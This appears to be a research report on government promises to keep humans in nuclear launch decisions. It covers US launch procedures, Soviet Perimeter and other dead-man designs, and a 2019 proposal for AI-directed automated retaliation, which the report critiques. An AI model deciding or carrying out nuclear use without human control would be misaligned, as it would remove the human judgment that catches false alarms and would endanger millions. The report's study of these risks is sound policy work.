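# Official Commitments to Keep Humans in Nuclear Launch Decisions

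## How does a nuclear launch order get made and carried out?

Since 2022, several governments with nuclear weapons have publicly promised that people, not machines, will control decisions to use them. The United States made the promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year, and President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024. The US Congress has put a related policy statement into law. None of these texts is a treaty, and the relevant passages are mostly a sentence or two long.

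Governments made these promises partly because artificial intelligence (AI) is spreading through the armed forces, and partly because of an older fear of machines that would retaliate after a country's leaders had died. The Soviet system Perimeter is the best-known example of such a machine. A launch involves many human acts, and how much a promise of human control rules out depends on which of them it protects. These acts take place within a system that officials call nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the US system has 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space. The United States has published more about its procedures than any other nuclear power.

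### Detecting and assessing an attack

American planners designed their launch procedures for a surprise Soviet missile attack, which is still the case with the tightest deadlines. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast might take half that.

Machines carry out the first steps. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine almost at once and send the data to ground stations. The stations pass it to three command centres: North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces from Nebraska; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. This account comes from *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists that draws on interviews with former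 officials.

People then have to work out what the data means. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a handbook chapter, divides this work into four steps. In the surveillance step, sensors detect and report events. Correlation combines those reports with intelligence. In the warning step, automated displays show the events, and officers check them by voice with the sensor sites. In the last step, assessment, a senior officer rather than a computer judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress. For North America, the assessment rests on sensor data and the NORAD commander's judgment.

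Officers also look for agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, normally infrared satellites and radar. The radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, would detect an ICBM roughly ten minutes after launch, a third of the way through its flight time. Knight-Boyle notes that a president might decide to fire before the radar data arrives.

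False alarms have tested these checks. In 1979 someone loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made displays show an attack that was not happening. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, found that officers had recognised every past false missile warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision. That is decent evidence for keeping people in the assessment. It is weaker evidence of how officers would do during a war, when, according to the same study, an enemy might already have damaged or destroyed some of the sensors.

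### The conference and the president's choice

If the warning looks credible, duty officers bring increasingly senior officials into a conference call. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably go straight to the president. Senior commanders, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would join the same emergency call, describe the attack and set out the possible responses. If the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the Pentagon command center opens a second, more formal call, the nuclear decision conference.

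Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the president does not need anyone's agreement to do so. A separate Congressional Research Service primer on launch authority cites a 2021 memorandum by General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Milley wrote that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the "chain of command".

The options take years to prepare. Military planners choose targets and match weapons to them, lawyers review the results, and a simplified list goes into a "black book" inside the "football", the satchel that a military aide keeps near the president at all times. A former aide compared the list to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can also ask STRATCOM for a new option, though in a crisis its planners could quickly put together only a strike with few weapons. Much of what outsiders know about this stage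 comes from former officials' recollections, and public accounts differ even on what the satchel holds. Knight-Boyle lists secure communications equipment, whereas the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes war plans but no communications gear.

Estimates of how long the president has to decide vary, partly because they measure different spans. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, subtracted the time needed to launch the missiles (two minutes for ICBMs, twelve for submarines) from a 30-minute flight, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts give the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, puts the time for weighing options at two to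 three minutes at best. If radar confirmation comes at minute ten of a 30-minute flight, and sending the order and firing the ICBMs take another three, about seventeen minutes remain for officers to finish their assessment, brief the president and authenticate the order.

All these figures assume that the president wants to fire the silo-based missiles before they are hit, but nothing obliges a president to do so. Submarines on patrol would survive an attack on US territory, and current policy allows the president to "ride out" a strike and respond later, as Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* points out.

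Analysts disagree about how free the choice would be in practice. Blair (2007) called much of the process in both the United States and Russia "quasi-automatic" and likened it to "going to war by checklist". Chambers and colleagues reject the image of a conveyor belt. They describe officials moving back and forth between assessing the situation and developing responses, with a nuclear strike as one possible outcome but not the default. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because a president can have every formal right to wait and still face deadlines that all favour an early decision. Blair's description fits a surprise attack best, while Chambers and colleagues consider a wider range of crises.

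The deadlines do not apply when the president starts the process. The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases in which the military wakes up the president from cases in which the president wakes up the military. In the second case, officers would have time to ask what was going on. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that an unexplained order would be "cause to pause" and talk with the president. Service members must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

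### Authentication and launch

To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The Pentagon command centre then converts the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, that contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles. Staff at the centre could send it within a minute of hearing the president's choice.

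Launch crews receive the message seconds later. They open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. The two officers in each ICBM crew then enter the number of the strike plan into a computer, which targets the missiles, and turn their keys together at the set time. Five crews control a squadron of 50 missiles, and each crew's key turn counts as one vote. Two votes launch the missiles, so the launch would go ahead even if three crews refused. The ICBMs could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives. On a submarine, the launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain. Knight-Boyle puts the delay there at about 15 minutes, and Lewis puts it at 12. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles in flight.

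The crews verify that the order is authentic. Their job does not include checking whether the warning behind it was sound, and they have neither the time nor the information to do so. Their check therefore protects well against an unauthorised launch but poorly against a mistaken one that the president has properly ordered.

In Britain, the prime minister has the authority to order a nuclear launch and leaves sealed instructions aboard the submarines in case the government is destroyed. In France, the president has this authority. Russia's president shares the command equipment with the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, and outsiders are unsure whether he needs their cooperation to launch. In China, authority lies with the Central Military Commission. Xi Jinping chairs it, but little is publicly known about whether he can order a launch alone.

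### Informing, deciding and executing

Chambers and colleagues divide the US process into three phases: situation assessment, the development and evaluation of courses of action, and direction of the force. More simply, these are informing, deciding and executing. Informing runs from the satellite's first detection to the president's briefing. Deciding covers the president's choice and the advice and options behind it. Executing runs from the authenticated order to the turning of keys.

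The official promises differ in which of these steps they mention. The 2022 US review refers to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, while some other texts mention only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that promised human control over only the decision could, without breaking its promise, let software carry out the entire attack assessment and show the president a single verdict. It could also replace the missile crews with an automatic link from the Pentagon to the silos.

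A promise to keep humans involved in the informing phase is hard to define because machines already do much of that work. No government could require a person to act before a satellite reports a heat signature, so it would have to specify which tasks in the phase need a person. Informing and deciding also become harder to separate as time runs short. A president with three minutes and one assessment on the screen has little else to go on, so whoever or whatever produced that assessment has made much of the decision.

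### The vocabulary of human control

A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot proceed until a person acts. In the ICBM squadron, for example, the missiles do not launch without votes from two crews. A human is *on the loop* when the system proceeds unless a person stops it. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships works this way in automatic mode, tracking and firing at incoming missiles while an operator watches and can stop it.

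A *positive human action* is something a person does, such as reading out a code or an officer turning a launch key. Failing to object does not count, so a Phalanx operator who watches the gun fire without intervening has not performed one, even if the operator approves of the shot.

*Launch under attack* means launching weapons after detecting an incoming attack but before it destroys them. The standard example is an order to launch American ICBMs while Russian warheads are still on their way to the silos. Because the missiles must be launched before the warheads land, this option creates the short deadlines described above. It is also the option for which faster machines are easiest to argue for.

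*Predelegation* is authority to launch that a leader gives to subordinates in advance, for use under stated conditions. American presidents began granting it in Eisenhower's time and later cut it back until none was left, as far as the public record shows. The last formal grant appears to have been to the NORAD commander, who from the 1960s until 1992 could use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend US or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach the civilian leadership. Kehler attributed the retreat to a gradual recognition that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Even without such authority, some submarine crews had the technical means to fire until 1997 if they lost contact with their commanders.

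### Where artificial intelligence is entering the system

Warning systems have long been automated, but machine learning is a more recent addition. According to Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 US-Chinese commitment while in government, most of the current modernisation of US nuclear forces replaces analogue equipment with digital and does not necessarily add AI. She says the likely exceptions are nuclear planning, which is part of making the decision, and early warning and the integration of intelligence data, which inform it.

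The clearest examples come from early warning. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. To reduce false tracks, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi writes that people still interpret the output of today's warning systems but may struggle to keep up as the volume of data grows.

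A more ambitious project began in September 2026. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (Defense Innovation Unit, 2026), a call for proposals from the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asks for AI that merges radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence into one picture of space and missile threats. New data must reach the display within five seconds, preferably two. The system is to provide pictures for human operators and direct feeds to automated command systems, with alerts that can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents it as a tool for missile defence, where seconds matter and the weapons are interceptors. But the Congressional Research Service notes that some missile defence radars also serve nuclear warning, so software bought for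 missile defence could end up informing nuclear warning too.

Accounts differ somewhat on how far AI has reached into nuclear operations. The STRATCOM commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and described their use in analysing large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted the remark in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Three months later, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to conventional planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The only nuclear use they named was the cybersecurity of NC3. Both accounts are probably right, since a command can rely on AI to sort its data without giving it any part in a launch.

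Kimball worries that speed will erode human oversight of the war plans as well as of the decisions they support. The president chooses from a list of prepared options, usually under time pressure. Software that helped write those options would have shaped the choice long before any satellite detected a launch.

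## What is a dead-man launch design, and who has built or proposed one?

Every step described so far needs a leader who is alive, in contact and able to choose. A *dead-man design* is any launch arrangement in which the absence of a human signal triggers or permits the next step towards launch. The name comes from the railways, where a driver has to keep a pedal or handle pressed while the train is moving. If the driver collapses and releases it, the brakes come on. The missing signal makes a train safer, but in a nuclear system it brings the weapons closer to firing. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, calls the message that activates the Soviet version "fail deadly".

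Governments have considered such arrangements because they fear decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off before they can order retaliation. An enemy who expects decapitation to work might be tempted to try it, but has much less to gain if the weapons will fire anyway. A dead-man design can also take some pressure off leaders, since a president who is sure of retaliation has less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning.

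However, silence from the leaders is poor evidence that they have died. A cable may have broken, or they may be alive and unable to agree. Designers therefore add a second condition, usually sensor readings that indicate nuclear explosions. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensors wrongly report explosions during one hour in 10,000 and that the link to the leaders fails during one hour in 1,000. If the two faults were unrelated, they would coincide in one hour in ten million, or about once in 1,100 years. But a single event can cause both. An earthquake can shake seismic sensors and break cables, and conventional bombing of command posts could cut links and set off blasts near the sensors. The estimate is therefore least reliable during a war, when such a system would matter.

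### Five designs

Four arrangements respond differently when sensors report nuclear explosions in a capital and nobody can reach the government. Under *automatic launch on silence*, a permanently active system detects both conditions and fires the weapons without human action. A system *armed in advance* does the same, but only if a leader switched it on earlier in the crisis. Under *delegation on silence*, launch authority passes to a crew, who must still act to fire the weapons. Under *sealed orders*, a commander concludes that the government is gone, opens written instructions and follows them.

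With a *veto window*, the system alerts leaders to a pending launch, which goes ahead unless they object before a deadline. The window could open even if the capital were untouched. This puts humans on the loop, as with the Phalanx gun in automatic mode. If leaders are asleep, undecided or cut off, the launch goes ahead just as if they had approved it. None of the real cases below works this way.

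| Design | What silence does | Who performs the last act | When people last choose | Can anyone call it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic launch on silence | Together with sensor data, fires the weapons | The machine | When officials approve the system and leave it running | Only by restoring the signal or switching the system off in time |
| Armed in advance | Together with sensor data, fires the weapons if a leader has armed the system | The machine | When the leader arms it | The leader can disarm it while still in contact |
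| Delegation on silence | Passes launch authority to a crew | The crew | At the time of launch | Leaders can regain contact, or the crew can decline |
| Veto window | Lets a pending launch proceed | The machine | Up to the deadline, if leaders receive the notice | Leaders can object before the deadline |
| Sealed orders | Leads a commander to open written instructions | The commander and crew | At the time of launch, under instructions a leader chose earlier | The leader can replace the orders beforehand, or the commander can refuse |

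Automatic launch on silence and a system armed in advance differ mainly in the length of time during which a fault could cause a launch. If leaders arm a system for ten days in a decade, a fault is dangerous only on those days, although they would fall during a severe crisis. A surprise attack might also kill the leaders before they arm the system. Delegating launch authority to a crew leaves the decision with people who might notice that the evidence is inconsistent, but only if they have information beyond the signals that gave them authority.

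### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet system Perimeter grew out of a strategy of riding out a nuclear attack and then retaliating. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a commission that recommended this strategy in the second half of the 1960s. The Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, so its leaders could not count on enough warning to launch before the warheads landed. They would wait for nuclear detonations on Soviet territory to confirm an attack. This protected them from false alarms, but the first warheads might kill the people who had to give the order to retaliate.

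Soviet engineers worked on a dead-man launch system from the 1970s. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, had the job of perfecting what West Hawaii Today (2012) calls a "partially automatic" system, which went on combat duty in 1985. Other witnesses say it entered service a few years earlier. The accounts agree on the broad sequence of events, though they come mostly from interviews and memoirs.

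In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. The national leadership first had to activate the system by sending what Podvig calls a preliminary command. The general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would probably all have joined the conference call beforehand, and they would have sent the command from their portable terminals, the Soviet "nuclear suitcases". The command connected the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch, so Podvig thinks the threshold for sending it was not especially high. It also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions held. Blair describes the General Staff sending part of the unlock codes to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow, which could then operate without further instructions.

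The next step was to establish that an attack had happened. Witnesses list different sensors, including seismic, light, radiation and air-pressure detectors. Using several kinds guarded against false alarms, since an earthquake would shake the ground without producing a flash or radiation. The American practice of checking satellites against radar serves the same purpose.

The reserve post also had to establish that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. If either was still in contact, it could give or withhold the order itself. Thompson (2009) writes in *Wired* magazine that if the lines were dead, launch authority would pass to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

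According to Blair, the bunker would then send the launch order through a buried low-frequency antenna to command rockets at sites as far as 600 miles away. These rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. They would record the order, launch themselves and fly for about 30 minutes over the Soviet missile fields, transmitting the order directly to the nuclear missiles below. Those missiles would fire without any action by local crews. Even missiles on trucks could launch this way.

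According to Blair's reconstruction, an exercise on 13 November 1984 tested most of this chain. The General Staff sent the activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The radio station near Moscow then passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to one of them, which left its silo and flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

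Perimeter's command rockets greatly reduced human control, even if people in the bunker made the decision. An American squadron needs votes from two crews to launch, whereas Perimeter could bypass the silo crews entirely, so the people in the bunker were the last who could stop a launch.

### Did anyone have to push the button?

Witnesses disagree about how much those people had to do. The sharpest contradiction is in interviews published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a study for the Pentagon. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, said in December 1992 that an automatic system called Dead Hand was in place. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would launch the command rockets without anyone pushing a button. When asked whether something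 like an earthquake could trigger it accidentally, he replied that the system was not on and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, gave a different account nine months later. He said that he and his subordinates had designed the sensor-triggered mechanism, and that his institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry had approved the concept. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had said that the system existed, and the trigger "was never realized".

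Other insiders disagree about whether the system was automatic. Vitalii Kataev, who worked on defence in the Central Committee, told Hines that a decision maker could remove a block at the centre, after which local triggers would fire the command rockets automatically. General Andrian Danilevich, who led the writing of the General Staff's main work on strategy, said that planners had considered an automatic system and rejected it because it could cause an accidental nuclear war. Yarynich told Thompson that the high command had turned down several fully automatic designs before 1985. He said that under Perimeter, the people in the bunker "can" (his emphasis) launch if there are explosions and all communications have failed.

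A 1985 Central Committee paper cited in Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) supports the sceptics. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the committee's military industry department, complained that officials had paid too little attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which the top leadership would activate in a crisis. He added that the Soviet Union would notify the adversary. His complaint would make little sense if such a system had already been on duty. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union never built it and that Perimeter is a communication system, which people often confuse with the automatic trigger.

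Part of the dispute comes from confusing rockets that bypass missile crews, which automate the execution of a launch order, with a sensor that launches those rockets, which automates the decision to give the order. Blair (1993) describes a system that is automated except for a small team present only for "certain mechanical procedures", and he treats it as a doomsday machine. Podvig (2006) objected that launching missiles without local crews has little to do with an automatic decision to retaliate. Smith's *The dead hand* (2009) is closer to Blair's account and describes a computer that waits for evidence of an attack, much like the machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

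The automatic trigger probably never went into service. Belyakov was writing at the time, and Surikov had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. Korobushin had relevant knowledge because he had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, but he brought up the Dead Hand to show that an American plan to attack the Soviet leadership would have been futile. His remarks also survive only in an interviewer's notes. Still, Podvig says that no outsider knows how much autonomy the operators of the reserve post had. They might have been told to use their judgment, or to launch once they had completed a checklist.

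Thompson doubts that having an officer make the final decision would have mattered much, because an officer alone underground, surrounded by evidence that an enemy had destroyed his country, would be under enormous pressure to follow a checklist. That is a fair warning about delegating launch authority when contact with leaders is lost. But an officer can still hesitate, try another telephone or doubt a sensor, which the fully automatic design did not allow.

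The designs that Korobushin, Kataev and Belyakov described all required leaders to activate the system during a crisis. They were therefore armed in advance, rather than permanently set to launch automatically on silence. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, combined two of the five ideas. Leaders armed it in advance, and if silence followed, authority passed to a crew.

Belyakov's parenthesis also raises the question of secrecy. A system cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it, and the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. Gizmodo's *Russia's doomsday machine still activated*, drawing on Thompson, gives it another purpose, which was to calm Soviet officers who wanted to fire early by assuring them that retaliation would still be possible later. This purpose fits the strategy of waiting that Podvig describes, and Perimeter could have served it even while secret.

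Little public information is available about Perimeter today. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia still kept the system on combat alert and was spending heavily to modernise it. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) reports that Colonel General Viktor Yesin, chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces in the mid-1990s, later described it as improved and functioning. Yesin had retired by then, so he was speaking from experience but not in an official capacity. His remark also does not establish how much the Russians have automated. Podvig expects the basic procedures to resemble the Soviet ones, although he notes that since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has mentioned nuclear use on receiving reliable data about a missile launch.

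### American delegation and British letters

The United States dealt with the same fear by spreading authority among officers. Blair wrote that American commanders could order retaliation under conditions similar to Perimeter's, notably lost contact with the national authorities and signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. He traced versions of this arrangement from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed in 1993 that it still applied. Later public evidence, described above, suggests that presidents have since withdrawn these grants of authority. Like Perimeter, the grants passed authority down when contact was lost, but they relied on much less machinery. The United States also had command rockets, but a person had to launch them.

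Blair also wrote that the American and Russian militaries held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, contrary to the common belief that an officer acting alone would be stopped by needing codes from the president. Delegating the launch decision therefore required changing who had authority more than changing the equipment.

Britain relies on sealed orders, known as the letters of last resort. One of a new prime minister's first tasks is to write them by hand, after a briefing on what a Trident missile can do. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) describes four identical letters, one for each Vanguard-class submarine. Each is kept in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News. The crew opens the letter only after determining that Britain has been attacked and that no orders are coming. When the prime minister changes, officials destroy the old letters unopened.

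The letters' contents are secret. Commentators usually list four possible instructions. The Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics* gives these as firing on particular targets, holding fire, using the commander's own judgment, or handing the submarine to an ally. This list may be based more on convention than on any official list. Tom Pashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* reports that in 2026 the Ministry of Defence responded to a freedom of information request by saying it held no information on the options. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, is the only one known to have discussed his thinking. He indicated that he would have supported retaliation as a last resort, and would have deeply regretted it if he had survived.

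These possible instructions have different effects if contact with the government is lost. If the letter tells the commander to fire, the launch carries out a choice the prime minister made in advance. If it leaves the matter to the commander, the loss of contact hands the decision to the commander. If it forbids firing, there is no launch. An enemy cannot tell which instruction is aboard, and the crew learns it only by opening the safe.

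The letters allow more time for a decision than Perimeter does, because a submarine on patrol would probably survive the attack. Its crew could spend hours or days trying to establish whether the government still existed. But a submarine has nothing like Perimeter's national network of explosion sensors, so the crew would have to infer a catastrophe from failed broadcasts and whatever else it could hear. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The bomber will always get through* (2024) argues that the letters are far less important than their near-mythical reputation suggests. They would matter only after every other way of giving an order had failed.

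### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* in August 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. Their argument starts with how little time leaders now have to decide on a response. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States, but ballistic missiles need half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote an engineer who gives as little as six minutes for a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound. They also worry that an enemy could use slower cruise missiles, which radar might miss, to destroy parts of the command system before the main attack.

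They argue that deterrence depends on an enemy believing it cannot prevent retaliation, and that a president with too little time to understand an attack and respond weakens that belief. They consider three remedies besides AI. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place weapons close to its adversaries, giving them the same short deadlines and a reason to negotiate. They see serious drawbacks in each and offer an AI-based command system as a fourth option.

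Under the article's proposal, the president would decide in advance which response should follow each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose the appropriate pre-approved response, and direct the forces to carry it out. The article does not mention a human confirmation between the detection and the order. It also does not specify whether missile crews would still turn keys, or how a president could cancel the order once the system had begun to act.

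Despite the title, the passage does not describe a dead-man design, because the launch would not depend on the president's death or silence. The system would act because it was faster than a living president, and it might do so while the president was still on the telephone. Lowther and McGiffin make a related distinction, writing that their system would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch" because it would determine the response from its own assessment of the threat. As Podvig describes it, the Soviet Perimeter system waited for both nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership, while the proposed American system would need neither condition because it could respond to incoming missiles.

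The rest of the article is more cautious than this passage. It says AI is "perhaps best poised to assist humans" in detecting attacks and matching them to planned options, and it acknowledges that AI's failures are numerous. It also notes that a system can't learn from repeated nuclear wars the way a program learns Go by playing it over and over. The article concludes that its main concern is the loss of decision time, not whether the United States chooses AI or another remedy.

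*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button" and compared it with the Soviet system. That description leaves out the president's prior decision but captures the part that most alarmed readers. The president would approve a response to a certain kind of attack in advance, and the software would judge whether such an attack was happening. Officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. An automated system that accepted the same data could have followed the president's instructions exactly and started a nuclear war.

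A second problem with the argument from speed is that the shortest deadline threatens the president more than the weapons. A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers roughly 550 kilometres in six minutes. If launched from a ship or submarine offshore, it could reach Washington in that time, but not the missile silos in the northern Great Plains. Delegating launch authority to another official, or issuing orders that remain in force if the president is killed, would address the danger to the president without relying on software to assess an attack. American submarines would also survive, and the president's successor could order them to fire later.

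Lowther and McGiffin offer a partial reply when they discuss the first option, saying that waiting would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans, the possible loss of the leadership and damage to the system that carries orders. Those dangers are real, but faster retaliation would not stop missiles already in flight. It could save lives only by deterring the attack, so the case for the proposal depends on whether an enemy would find automated retaliation much more convincing than the threat from submarines. The Soviet Union had less warning time than the United States and still chose to wait for explosions. A Soviet document cited by Podvig assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an American attack, and that those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

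Lowther and McGiffin returned to the subject in a later *War on the Rocks* article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, published in the same magazine, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) cite both articles as arguing that an American dead hand would deter an attack on Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves worry that a country could invade a neighbour and threaten automatic nuclear strikes on anyone who came to its aid, a different use of automation that they explored in a survey experiment with British members of parliament.

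## What did the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promise?

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) commits the United States, in one sentence on page 13, to keeping a human "in the loop" in all cases for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The commitment came three years after Lowther and McGiffin first suggested an automated American response.

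The Pentagon published the review on 27 October 2022, in one document with the National Defense Strategy and a review of missile defence. Two early analyses did not mention the review's sentence on keeping a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a short summary for Congress, covers deterrence, alliances, new weapons and arms control. Kimball (2022), in *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals*, concentrated on Biden's retreat from an earlier pledge to narrow the purpose of nuclear weapons. Kimball devoted a speech to human control four years later.

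### The paragraph around the sentence

The sentence closes a paragraph about accidents, and neither mentions artificial intelligence. The department is concerned there that an accidental or unauthorised launch could lead to an unintended nuclear war. It says American ICBMs are on day-to-day alert but not on a "hair trigger", because technical safeguards and several layers of control guard against a mistaken launch. It also says that redundant sensors able to survive an attack would give the president reliable information and time to consider it. In the scenarios that officials find most plausible, there would be time for "full deliberation".

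The department then says that the United States keeps the ability to launch under attack but "does not rely on" it for a credible response, since its forces could absorb a first strike and still retaliate. The promise to keep humans in launch decisions comes next. In the following paragraph, the department rejects calls to take more ICBMs off alert, arguing that doing so could give an adversary more reason to attack in a crisis.

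The department cited the human in the loop as one of several reasons for thinking the existing posture safe enough. It promised to "maintain" a human role, which implies that the role already existed, so American practice in 2022 is the best available guide to what the promise protects. Officers were responsible for assessing warnings, the president for choosing a response, and crews for turning keys. Satellites detected launches without human help, and the department evidently saw no conflict between that and its promise.

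### What each phrase covers

The department promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases." That phrase comes directly after the remarks on launch under attack, so the promise must cover that option as well as slower ones. The department's reassurance about time for deliberation covers only the most plausible scenarios, which may not include a massive surprise attack. The promise of a human in the loop is not limited to those scenarios, and the department made no exception for small strikes, a war already in progress or damaged communications.

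The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review put "in the loop" in quotation marks and did not define it. The phrase usually means that a process stops until a person acts. The commitment does not specify that person's rank, what information they must have or how long they must have to decide. An analyst who accepts a computer's assessment after two seconds is in the loop, and so is a general who spends ten minutes questioning it. The commitment also requires only "a human", so taken literally it would allow the Pentagon to cut American missile crews from two officers to one.

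The requirement applies to "actions", so a person at one point in the chain is not enough if there are critical actions elsewhere. But the department did not list the critical actions. It probably meant the points where somebody exercises judgment or passes on authority, such as the NORAD commander's assessment or the authentication of an order. It cannot have meant every action on which the outcome depends, since that would include the satellites' detection of a launch. Many tasks fall in between, such as merging radar and satellite tracks or estimating where warheads will land. Officials could decide that one of these was routine, hand it to software and maintain that they had kept the commitment.

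"Informing" is the most unusual part of the promise, because it extends the human role to the assessment of an attack. It is unclear what else the word covers. War plans that officers wrote years earlier and intelligence about an enemy's intentions both inform the president's choice in the ordinary sense, but the department did not specify whether a person must be in the loop for either.

It is unclear how many of the current human steps in "executing" a decision are critical. Staff at the Pentagon command centre send the order, and crews in the field act on it. The promise would let the Pentagon connect the command centre directly to the silos if only sending the order is critical, but not if both steps are. The human role ends at launch for a ballistic missile, but a bomber crew continues executing the order until it releases its weapons, so the promise covers hours of flight for bombers.

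The phrase "decisions by the President" ties the commitment to the only official who can order a launch. The department assumed, but did not explicitly promise, that a human would make the decision. It promised human involvement in the work before and after the decision. It did not specify when the president must decide or how far the president may rely on a machine's recommendation.

Finally, the promise covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Elsewhere in the review, the department states that the United States would try to end any nuclear conflict "at the lowest level of damage possible". That would include an order to stop, which could hold back missiles that crews had not yet launched and recall bombers. It is less clear whether the promise covers decisions between the start and the end. Choosing targets for a second wave might count as initiating nuclear use again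 or merely as continuing it. Raising the alert level of the forces seems to fall outside the promise, because "employment" means use, although an enemy might take it as preparation for an attack.

### What Directive 3000.09 adds

The Pentagon also has a rule on human judgment in weapons generally. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let the people who command or operate a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, and the department updated it in January 2023, three months after publishing the posture review.

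This standard is looser than requiring a human in the loop. The Phalanx gun can meet it in automatic mode, with an operator who only watches, because officials can judge supervision to be appropriate for shooting down incoming missiles. The posture review is therefore stricter for nuclear weapons. The directive helps in practice by giving the department's engineers and contractors a rule to follow while they design a weapon. However, the rule applies to weapon systems, so software that merges warning data or helps draft war plans would seem to fall outside it, even though such software could influence a launch.

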